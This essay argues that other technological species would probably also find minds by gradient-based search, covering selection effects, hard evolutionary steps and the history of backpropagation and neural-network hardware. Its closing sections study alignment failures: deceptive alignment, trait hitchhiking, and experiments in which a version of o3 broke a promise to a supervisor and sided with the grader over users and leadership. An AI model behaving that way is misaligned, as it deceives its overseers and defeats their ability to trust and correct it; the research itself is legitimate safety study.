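Near the bottom of a simple bowl, the largest improvement one step can make is proportional to the squared slope in that step's direction. Random changes to *N* numbers therefore need roughly *N* trials to match one gradient step. Computing the whole gradient takes only about as much computation as a few runs of the network, so for a trillion numbers the gradient's advantage is a factor of several hundred billion.

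That is about the size of the gap at the published low end, but the calculation simplifies evolution too much for the match to mean much. Natural selection adjusts a relatively short genome rather than each connection in the brain, sex combines useful mutations from different ancestors, and the brain then learns on its own. Still, the calculation shows how a search can take astronomically less computation than evolution without anyone understanding its results any better. Shulman and Bostrom had noticed a related waste in evolution, which keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal and makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.

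The other shortcut is data that an intelligent species has already produced. A language model learns from text written by people, whose brains took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. The model is corrected on every word it predicts, while natural selection tests an animal's genes roughly once per lifetime. The $10^{27}$ operations exclude the computation evolution needed to produce those brains. Gradient descent used a 300-billionth as many operations as evolution, but it did a different job because it started with the writing of an intelligent species.

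Nobody has measured how much each shortcut contributed. AlphaZero learned without records of human play, but only in board games with exact rules. A general mind trained only on material that no intelligent being had made would be much better evidence, but nobody has built one.

Gradients are mathematics, so any species that discovers calculus and develops abundant computing power could use them. The shortcut of training on existing records is less certain, because a species that wrote little down would have less to train on.

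### Every observer sees a success

Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, and the human example is much weaker evidence for this than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case they call Hard Intelligence, in which workable designs for minds are so rare that only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life ever develops human-level intelligence. The observable universe has nowhere near that many planets. But if the whole universe is big enough, a few intelligent species will still evolve somewhere, and each will find that evolution succeeded in its own history, just as it would if intelligence evolved on most planets with life.

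This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes produce observers. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it in bats. But even if intelligence were very hard to evolve, we would still find it on our own planet, because a planet where it failed to evolve has nobody to notice.

Two principles dominate the dispute over how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should treat themselves as one random draw from some reference class of observers, such as "evolved intelligent beings". Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

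Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them wakes up, learns all this, and finds that their room number is between 1 and 10. Everyone would find this if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred would if it landed tails. Under SSA, the odds are therefore 100 to 1 for heads. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number cancels that advantage, so the odds are even.

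Under SSA, the fact that human intelligence evolved is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every evolved intelligent being would observe that intelligence had evolved on its planet either way. The evolution of sonar, however, is evidence about how hard sonar is to evolve. If the two hypotheses are that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 100. SIA, by contrast, does treat our existence as evidence about intelligence. If intelligence is not hard to evolve, there are $10^{1000}$ times as many observers like us, so SIA favours that hypothesis by the same factor. Even evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

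SIA draws a strong conclusion from the mere fact that we exist. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. People who accept that can regard the evolutionary arguments as safe from the selection effect. SSA's weakness is that its results depend on the choice of reference class. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) includes all conscious life, animals as well as humans. With that reference class, our being human would be very unlikely if human-level minds were rare on planets with animals, so SSA also favours their being fairly common.

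### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Without a settled theory, the most useful evidence is what observers were not bound to see. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) proposes that we can argue an evolutionary step was probable only if it occurred off the human ancestral line, and suggests looking at octopuses.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to develop more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages independently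 arrive at the same result. Because humans could have existed without these abilities evolving in octopuses or crows, these cases count against the idea that getting from simple nervous systems to learning and tool use takes extraordinary luck.

Octopuses and crows are weaker evidence about human-level intelligence. Their brains may work in ways that do not extend to that level, just as chess programs do not extend to other tasks. No other animal has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented it by occupying the niche and wiping out their nearest rivals.

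The lineages also share an ancestor. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) warns that every case of convergence depends on something that came before it. Sharks and dolphins evolved the same streamlined shape, but both started as vertebrates. Eyes evolved many times, but Shulman and Bostrom note that they all use proteins that the common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor may similarly have had some rare feature that made intelligent descendants possible. The lineages also shared an environment, which could have been lucky in ways we can't detect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that we cannot learn from Earth's record how catastrophes generally affect evolution, because observers only see a history that led to them.

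If evolution had to get through several hard steps in order, and each would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable, we can learn almost nothing about a step's difficulty from how long it took. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when people hear only about the successes. Even a lock that would take a million years on average opens within the hour in every success they hear about.

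The time left over does reveal something about the number of locks. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within their habitable period *T*, the share that have done so by time *t* is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans arrived about 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, 21% of the planets that completed them all would do so at least that early. That share would be about 1% with twenty steps and about two in ten billion with a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and at most one since the human line split from that of chimpanzees.

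Each of those few steps could still be arbitrarily improbable, so Hard Intelligence remains possible. But most of the improbability would have to lie in early steps, perhaps the origin of life or of complex cells, which AI engineers do not have to repeat. The same timing also counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve, because then it should have appeared much earlier.

### What trained AI adds

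Artificial minds are a second case of finding minds by search. This case does not have the same selection effect, because humans would have been here to see the result even if training had failed. They might have built excellent computers, run gradient descent for eighty years, and got nothing more capable than a machine that reads postcodes.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a species with cheap computing has a 50% chance of getting capable AI by training within its first eighty years of computers if good learned systems are easy to find, and a 1% chance if they are hard to find. Seeing this happen multiplies the odds in favour of "easy" by 50, so someone who thought "hard" was ten times as likely should now think "easy" is five times as likely. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the corresponding factor for human evolution is exactly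 1, so the odds don't change.

Shulman and Bostrom also worry that neurons themselves might contain some hidden, extraordinary piece of design. Trained systems bear on this worry because they work even though their artificial neurons are far simpler than biological ones and leave out almost all of the chemistry. People got the idea for artificial neurons from brains, but any species that thinks with something like a nervous system can get the same hint.

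People still disagree about how much of a mind training has produced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and says that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. At the model's launch, OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two months later, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a trial of six models, including the successor GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

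These models learned largely from human writing, so their success does not refute Hard Intelligence. Intelligent brains could be almost impossible to evolve and still be easy to imitate once they have produced a lot of writing. But the difficulty of evolving them mainly affects how many technological species exist. Each such species already has intelligent members who could supply examples, and the human case is evidence that search can work with such examples.

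Biological evolution is stronger evidence that search can produce minds than that other methods cannot. Human researchers largely gave up on building general minds by hand once training began to produce results, so nobody knows how far another century of that work would have got.

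## How much of the human path another species would repeat

Some of the events that led human researchers from hand-built systems to training look like luck. The text used in an early breakthrough came from a lawsuit, and people who wanted better video games paid for the development of the chips used in a later one. If researchers adopted training only because of accidents like these, another species could easily use a different method.

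An accident can determine whether something happens at all, or only when it happens. If the lawsuit made learned systems arrive twenty years earlier, a species without such a lawsuit would probably still develop them later, unless it found another route to AI first. An accident's importance also depends on how broadly we describe the outcome, since an accident that greatly affected language models may not have affected search in general.

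### A lawsuit and 100 million words

In 1969 J. R. Pierce, an executive director at Bell Laboratories, called for a halt to all research on speech recognition. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), he thought engineering would not solve the problem until computers had as much linguistic expertise as a native speaker. Two years later IBM set up a group that made progress by leaving out most of the linguistics.

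Xiaochang Li, a historian of the field, describes the IBM group's method in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. While other researchers were writing elaborate formal rules of language, the IBM group used statistics from a large sample of text to predict the most likely sequence of words. Suppose a recording could be either "the mail came late" or "the male came late". A linguist might write a rule about what sort of thing tends to arrive late, whereas a statistical program checks how often the words in each version occur together in its sample and picks the more common combination.

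This takes a lot of text, and in the 1970s very little text was in a form computers could read. IBM had some because the US government was suing it under antitrust law from 1969 to 1982. It had filled a warehouse with keypunch operators, who typed over 100,000 pages of witness testimony onto punched cards. The researchers reused this testimony, about 100 million words, as training material. (That comes to 1,000 words a page, a lot for a typed transcript, so at least one of the figures is probably inexact.) The group's motto, quoted by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, was "There's no data like more data." IBM also gave the group more computing power than anyone else had.

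The approach then spread through language processing and into machine vision and bioinformatics. Li, who has since written a book on this history, *Divination Engines* (2026), concludes that the rise of data-driven machine learning was "neither natural nor inevitable".

That argument is convincing for IBM in the 1970s, because without the lawsuit the group would have had much less text, and Pierce's opinion might have prevailed for longer. It is less convincing for the following fifty years. Newspapers, publishers and offices were moving their text onto computers for their own reasons, and by the end of the century the web held far more than 100 million words. Anyone could have tried the statistical method then. Fred Jelinek, who ran the IBM group, called it "the natural way for the machine", pointing out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Nobody can test this, but the lawsuit seems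 to explain when the change happened better than why it happened.

### Chips for games and pictures from the web

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes a more general kind of luck, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

For decades, the available computers were poorly suited to neural networks. An ordinary processor works through its instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel. Training a network takes enormous numbers of simple multiplications, most of which could run at the same time, so an ordinary processor wastes much of its time waiting. The unusual machines that engineers built in the 1980s, including the Connection Machine and the computers of Japan's Fifth Generation project, were designed for logic programming. AI researchers'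 favourite languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic.

Neural networks then benefited from what Hooker calls a "hardware fluke". Video games must calculate the colour of many points on a screen at once, so companies made graphics chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Researchers found that these chips were also good at training networks. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

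The decisive demonstration needed more luck, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, software that let people use its graphics chips for other calculations. Investors saw little point in it, and by the end of 2008 the share price had dropped by 70%. Meanwhile the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team were building ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures found through Google's image search. Labelling them with student help would have taken more than 18 years, but Amazon had just opened Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which cut the time to two years.

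In 2012 a team from Toronto entered the annual ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a network they had trained on two gaming chips. Its five best guesses included the right label for 85% of the pictures, ten percentage points more than the previous winner's. AlexNet was much like a network Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read documents, except that it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 60,000.

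Without gamers, the web or Mechanical Turk, AlexNet probably would not have happened in 2012. But the programs it beat were also learned systems. Support vector machines, which learn from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes, had won the contest in 2010 and 2011. People usually designed the features these programs used, as Liu notes in *backstory of backpropagation*, so their makers understood more of how they worked. Still, if AlexNet had failed, computers would have gone on learning to recognise pictures from data. The luck affected level 3, neural networks trained by gradient descent, but not level 2.

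Other teams were close behind, or even ahead. In 2011 a Swiss laboratory won contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognising traffic signs with networks trained on graphics chips, without ImageNet. This account comes from the laboratory's leader, Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*. He admits to an interest in the matter, but the contest dates and winners can be checked. Hooker cites similar work from 2004 and 2006. If several groups picked up the same chips for the same purpose within a few years, the discovery did not depend on any one of them.

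Such chips also have uses besides games. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had hoped that scientists would use them to simulate weather and look for oil. A species without eyes would have no use for graphics, but it would presumably still want to forecast storms. Games, however, supplied millions of customers. Hooker describes promising chips for neural networks from the early 1990s that soon disappeared because there was no consumer market to pay for them. A species without some equivalent of gamers might therefore get its chips later and at a higher price.

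Ideas also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can create a market for machines that are not yet common by writing algorithms for them. This makes the lottery fairer in the long run, but it can also lock in an early winner. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), chips optimised for Transformers, the design behind most language models, may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

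The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* suggests that other AI techniques might have prevailed if graphics chips had never arrived. This would be an example of lock-in, in which a technology that gets ahead by chance attracts users, tools and investment, which put it further ahead. The essay cites Klinger and colleagues (2020), who analysed about 100,000 AI papers and found that the variety of topics stopped growing in the mid-2010s and then began to decline, even though the number of papers was rising fast. It adds that the decline may be a sign of efficiency, with fewer people pursuing unproductive lines of research.

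Lock-in is a good reason to doubt that another species would use Transformers, and some reason to doubt that it would use anything like today's neural networks. But it is a poor reason to expect that the species would design a mind by hand. For a quarter of a century, most mainstream AI researchers worked on hand-written rules, with programming languages suited to the work and specially built machines, and they still did not produce a general mind.

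Most of the alternatives that Hooker thinks may be losing out today are other ways of learning. One is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs badly on current chips. Hooker's main evidence that something better is possible is the brain, which learns through local changes to its connections and needs far fewer labelled examples than current AI systems. A species whose hardware favoured a more brain-like method would have different machines from ours but would probably find them just as hard to understand.

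### Backpropagation, invented again and again

Several people independently invented backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in layered networks. This suggests that gradient descent is not a peculiarly human idea, since we would expect one person to have thought of such an idea and everyone else to have copied it.

The smallest useful example has one layer in the middle. The network multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3, which gives a middle value of 6, and then multiplies that by a weight of 4, which gives 24. The right answer is 20, so the squared error is 16. Backpropagation starts from the end:

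- The error grows by 8 per unit of output (twice the miss of 4).
- The output is 6 times the second weight, so the error grows by 8 × 6 = 48 per unit of that weight.
- The output is also 4 times the middle value, so the error grows by 8 × 4 = 32 per unit of the middle value.
- The middle value is 2 times the first weight, so the error grows by 32 × 2 = 64 per unit of that weight.

In a real network, thousands of weights may feed into one middle value, and all of them can reuse the 32, which is why gradients take so little computation. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that computing the gradient along with the answer usually takes only about 1.5 times as much work as computing the answer alone, however many variables there are.

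At least five people or groups seem to have found this method between about 1965 and 1985, after control engineers had come close:

| Date | Who | What they wanted it for | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus (US) | Controlling systems that change over time | Worked in the same field |
| About 1965, published 1971 | Ostrovskii (Soviet Union) | Models of chemical processes | None that the histories mention |
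| 1970 | Linnainmaa (Finland) | Estimating rounding errors | Wrote it up in Finnish; hardly anyone cited the thesis before the 2010s |
| About 1971 | Werbos (US) | A mathematical version of Freud's theory of the mind | Had a control theorist on his thesis committee |
| 1982 | Rumelhart (US) | Training layered networks | Had not heard of Werbos |
| 1985 | Parker (US) | Training layered networks | Came across Werbos's work; Rumelhart's group heard of Parker only later |

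Historians disagree about who invented backpropagation, mostly because they disagree about what counts as the same method. Hooker dates the invention to 1963. In an earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber grants that the control systems of the 1960s were already efficient but credits Linnainmaa, whose version works for any network. Liu credits Werbos because Linnainmaa's thesis had no influence on neural networks.

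People invented backpropagation independently several times. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes several reinventions within machine learning alone. Rumelhart counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries. His co-author Geoffrey Hinton agreed in a 2018 interview, cited in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that many people had invented it before their famous 1986 paper. Griewank reinvented the method in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient took much more computation than the function itself.

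The variety of the inventors' purposes matters at least as much as the number of inventors. People wanted gradients for chemical plants, electronic circuits, rounding errors and weather forecasts. A species with no interest in AI would have plenty of reasons to find the method, and would already have it if it later turned to AI.

Layered networks that learn also appeared in several countries. In Soviet Ukraine in 1965, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks by adding one layer at a time, fitting it to the data, and removing units that did not help on held-back examples. By 1971 they had a network with eight layers. In Japan, Shun-Ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all the layers together by gradient descent, and in 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima published the basic layout that AlexNet later used. Ivakhnenko and Lapa's method learned from data without sending gradients back through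 the whole network, so there is more than one way to reach level 2.

Inventing backpropagation was much easier than getting anyone to use it. The method needs quantities that vary smoothly, but when Werbos took his idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator". He said nobody would believe two non-biologists over the biologists. Hinton at first told Rumelhart that the method would not work. Later he asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, and all ten students refused. He returned to it only after failing for more than a year to make his preferred method, the Boltzmann machine, work well. Meanwhile, his collaborator Terrence Sejnowski had found backpropagation about ten times faster.

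The strong prejudice against backpropagation lasted for years, but it gave way once people ran the two methods side by side. Other species will have their own prejudices. As long as somebody compares the methods, these should mostly affect when they adopt the better one.

### One planet is not six

The inventors in the table were much less independent than six species would be. All of them used the chain rule, the piece of calculus for multiplying slopes along a chain, which Leibniz had written down in 1676. Linnainmaa studied in Helsinki, where people who needed heavy computing had to travel to Copenhagen to use an American IBM machine, and the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park. Rumelhart had read the American pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s. Larry Ho, the control theorist on Werbos's committee, had co-written a 1969 book that some people now credit with the invention, though he doubted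 that Werbos's version would work, so the connection may not have helped much. Liu thinks that control theory "practically compels us to find backpropagation", and both superpowers were funding control theory for their missiles and spacecraft.

A small calculation shows what the shared background does to the evidence. If discoveries turn up at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

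$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Backpropagation was discovered five times in twenty years, which suggests a rate of about 0.25 discoveries a year. At that rate, the chance that humans would have gone a century without discovering it is around one in seventy billion, so its discovery on Earth was almost certain.

But all five discoveries were made on one planet, so they are weak evidence about how much $\lambda$ varies between planets, even though they are good evidence about its value on ours. The rate depends on how many mathematicians there are, what they learn at school, what they read and what machines they have. Another species might have a rate a thousand times lower, which would give it only a 2.5% chance of finding the method within a century.

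Some of the background the inventors shared matters less than it seems to. They all had access to computers, but this hardly weakens the comparison, because a technological species has computers by definition. Calculus is not part of that definition, but people seem to have developed it more than once. Schmidhuber mentions Madhava of Sangamagrama and his school in Kerala, who did fundamental work on it in the 14th century, some three hundred years before Leibniz and Newton. If none of that work reached Europe, this is about as close as human history comes to independent invention on two planets. But the inventors all had human brains, so historical research can't show whether a species with different brains would invent the same things.

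Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, reach a similar view in a very different way, by treating the history of the universe as one long dynamical process. They write that once a species has abstract mathematics and formal computation, gradient-based learning "may also be dynamically favoured", because it searches efficiently when resources are limited. They consider many details of Earth's path contingent, from DNA and one lineage of primates to semiconductors and backpropagation. Including backpropagation is hard to reconcile with how often people discovered it. Their account is a way of describing history and can't be tested as a model.

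Some writing about space-faring civilisations assumes that they get into space by way of AI, and that this AI relies on scaled-up computing. It argues briefly that natural evolution is too slow, that biological enhancement is too limited, and that uploaded minds would either come after general AI or need the same computing. It allows that it may be wrong about enhancement, and it leaves open whether humanity is abnormal in taking the AI route. It states the convergent view clearly but adds no evidence for it.

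### Changing the species

Most of the accidents in human history delayed or sped up progress by a few decades at most. Whether a delay of that size changes the route depends on how quickly another route could succeed, and the same formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose the other routes together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in any given year. A 16-year delay, which ImageNet would have faced without Mechanical Turk, gives them a 1.6% chance of succeeding first, and a 40-year delay gives them 4%. If their chance is 1 in 100 a year, the figures are 15% and 33%. The higher rate might apply to a species whose brains are easy to scan, or one that breeds fast.

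**Little recorded text** would affect only level 4, language models. A species that writes a lot but has no internet might still be able to build them by typing its writing into computers. At 40 words a minute, typing IBM's 100 million words would take about 20 person-years of work. Typing a trillion words, which is nearer to what a modern language model needs, would take about 200,000 person-years, a big project but one that a determined civilisation could manage.

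A species that wrote down only formulas and engineering drawings could still train networks on other material, so level 3 would still apply. But its first capable machines might contain a lot of information about engineering and very little about the species itself.

**Costly computing.** This is the only change that affects level 1, and it affects the other three levels as a result. Schmidhuber estimates that computing cost billions of times more in 1967 than in 2022. A species stuck at 1967 prices could have all of Amari's ideas and never get beyond something like his experiment, a five-layer network in which two layers learned, so its researchers would be right to prefer other methods.

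If computing gets cheaper slowly, the effect is again a delay. The price of human computing fell by a factor of about 1,000 between 1970 and 1985. A species that needed 150 years for the same fall would have an extra 135 years in which to find another route to AI. If the chance of finding one were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance over that period would be about 13%. The price of human computing has fallen by a similar factor several more times since 1985.

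**Very long lives** could change what researchers choose, in either direction. Someone with a thousand-year career would see computing become a million times cheaper, and would be less likely to treat the present amount as fixed, the mistake Sutton complained about. But long lives would also keep people with old opinions in charge. Minsky was still calling backpropagation "not a good discovery" in 1991, some twenty years after Werbos had come to see him. If someone like Minsky ran a field for five centuries, the other routes would have about a 39% chance of arriving in that time, even at the lower rate.

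Long-lived researchers might also choose to wait for a proper theory of minds. That would disrupt level 2, because they might never try learning from data even though it would have worked.

A species with one unified society might be less likely to repeat the human path, because it could stop a line of research everywhere at once. On Earth nobody had that power. Pierce wanted speech research to end, and IBM started a new group anyway. When neural networks went out of fashion in America, Ivakhnenko was working on them in Ukraine, and Amari and Fukushima were working on them in Japan. Hinton kept going through the years of little support by moving between four institutions in a decade. Competition between companies and between states also pushes each of them towards the quickest method that works, which has usually been training.

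A single research authority would remove both the refuges for unfashionable research and the pressure to hurry. It could keep several approaches going at once, which competing laboratories do badly according to the OECD essay, but its mistakes could also affect all research at the same time. Like long lives, a single authority would not change the mathematics of learning, but it would affect levels 2 and 3 through funding decisions. In the early 1980s, the respectable choice would have been a larger version of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which built machines for logic, and neural networks might have had to wait until the authority admitted failure.

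## Why systems found by search are hard to align

Training scores only what a system does on the cases it covers, not why the system does it. A system that tells the truth because it values honesty and one that tells the truth because somebody might check will get the same scores as long as somebody might check. This is true whenever a species starts training its systems, though accidents of history, long lives and a single research authority can all affect when it starts.

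This is the simplest form of the goal-learning problem. How serious the problem is depends on how many rules fit the training and which of them the search tends to find.

### Eight rules with perfect scores

Suppose a machine looks after a grain store and reports the stock to its owner. It meets ten kinds of situation, and in each its rule gives a yes or a no to the question "report the true figure?" Training covers seven of them, such as a full store, a poor harvest and a leaking roof, and the right answer is always yes. Training leaves out the other three. In one, the owner has no way to check the figure. In another, the true figure would lead the owner to replace the machine. In the third, the machine could alter the records the owner checks against.

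A complete rule is a list of ten answers, so there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible rules. Training settles seven of the answers and leaves three open, so the number of rules with a perfect score is

$$2^{10-7} = 2^3 = 8$$

Suppose a system can meet ten kinds of situation, with two possible ways to act in each, and training covers seven of them. Eight rules then fit the training. One is the rule the owner wanted, and another tells the truth except when the owner cannot check. Even a billion examples of the seven familiar kinds would not distinguish between them. Covering one more kind would halve the number of rules to four, but a general mind will meet far more than ten kinds. If training left out 100 of them, about $10^{30}$ rules would fit.

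A search that picked among the eight at random would find the intended rule one time in eight, but gradient descent reaches some rules much more readily than others, often the ones that are simple for the network to represent. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. The owner is relying on it to find the intended rule, though nobody chose it for that purpose. If "always tell the truth" were ten times as likely to be found as each of the other seven, the owner would get it 10 times in 17, or 59% of the time. If "tell the truth when the owner can check" were just as likely as "always tell the truth", the figure would drop to 38%.

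The owner could fill some of the gaps with more training, but it is hard to train the machine for cases where nobody can check what it does, because training requires somebody to check. The owner can stage a situation that looks unobserved, but this only works until the machine is clever enough to recognise the staging.

Real systems have gone wrong in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to find pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray, which predicted pneumonia well in the training images but had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

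### What agents in a maze come to value

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents in mazes to see how a search settles such ambiguities. Each agent gained a point for reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, and lost a tenth of a point for every other move. Twelve agents learned to pursue one object, and the other 96 had a second stage of training with a goal that could differ from the first. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen, and ran each pair 100 times.

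An agent trained only on red crosses would have earned the same reward by following either "go to red things" or "go to crosses". Across the agents, shape tended to matter more than colour, although nobody had rewarded that preference. This fits earlier findings about the type of image network the agents used, and another species' networks might just as well favour colour or smell.

The agents were also surprisingly consistent about objects they had never had to choose between. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* and modelled the chance that an agent prefers object *A* to object *B* as

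$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A lead of 1 in the score means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So the agents still competently pursued something in unfamiliar mazes, though not necessarily what their makers intended.

Agents also tended to keep some attraction to features of the goal they learned in the first stage of training, even when the second stage did not reward those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the attraction to it grew stronger and held back learning of the new feature, so swapping the two stages could change what an agent ended up pursuing.

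Brown and Young built a model with only a few parameters that predicted much of this behaviour from an agent's training history alone. Makers who cannot read their systems might therefore still be able to forecast how they will behave in new situations. But this result comes from a maze with two objects in it, and may not extend to a system complex enough to write software.

### Traits that nobody scored

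Training can also strengthen traits that have nothing to do with the task, if they happen to go along with high scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this "trait hitchhiking". They derived a description of it for reinforcement learning and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

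$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the score, and a bar means an average. The left side is the change in the average trait after one round of selection. The covariance on the right measures how strongly the trait and the score vary together.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 30 sound confident and 70 sound hesitant. Of these, 24 of the confident answers and 35 of the hesitant ones are right. The next round copies only the 59 right answers, so the confident share rises from 30% to 41%. The equation gives the same rise, since dividing the covariance of 0.063 by the average score of 0.59 gives 0.107. If confident answers stay 1.6 times as likely to be right as hesitant ones, about 98% of answers will sound confident after ten rounds, even though the makers rewarded only correctness.

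Actual reinforcement learning adjusts the model in small steps and does not literally copy answers, but Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. Since the mathematics describes selection in general, it should apply to any species that improves its systems by scoring them. The equation implies that makers who watch only the score will miss some of what they are selecting. The results need not be harmful, because good traits can hitchhike as well as bad ones.

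### When the learned system has a goal

The machine in the grain store followed a list of answers. A more capable system might work out its answers by planning towards a goal, and it would then matter what that goal was. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the term "inner alignment".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" points out that a search can produce a system that itself searches. Its example of something optimised that does not search is a bottle cap. People optimised the cap's shape for keeping water in, but the cap does not compare possibilities the way a chess program compares moves. If training produces a system that does search, the objective its makers use to score it may differ from the objective it uses to choose its actions. Training pushes the second towards the first only to the extent that a difference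 between them affects the score.

The most troubling case in the paper is deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has a goal that reaches beyond its current training, understands that the search will change it if it scores badly, and expects that threat to end eventually. It then has a reason to score well now, whatever its goal is, and pursue the goal later. Its behaviour in training would be excellent and would reveal very little about its goal.

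All of this was theoretical in 2019. It was an argument about what search could produce, without an estimate of how often it would.

### Learning what the grader wants

More recent experiments have looked for a related goal: getting a good score, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour is guided by its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs.

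Seeking reward is different from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the makers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could fake a pass on a software test but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the fake. The model seeks reward without hacking, but it would lose its reason to do what its makers want if there were no grader.

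The grader usually rewards what the makers want, so observing a model does not show whether it is following the grader or the makers. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain programming style and users prefer the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it believes graders reward, that belief must be affecting its choices.

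The team applied this test to several stages of a capabilities training run for OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model sided increasingly with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, how much the model favored one over the other changed much less. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions were simply more responsive to any document.

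In a test of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

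Each percentage comes from about 300 trials. The late version had been breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it honest once it believed honesty was to its advantage. A maker who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that training had produced an honest model.

In another case, a late version was asked for a random odd number and answered 4. Next to the request was a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

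The method seems to measure what it is meant to. The team trained three models to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the test correctly identified that party each time. On a model that other researchers had trained to cheat, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the team's shorter account of the work, adds that a second cheating model moved far less, which matched its makers' view of how deeply it had taken up cheating.

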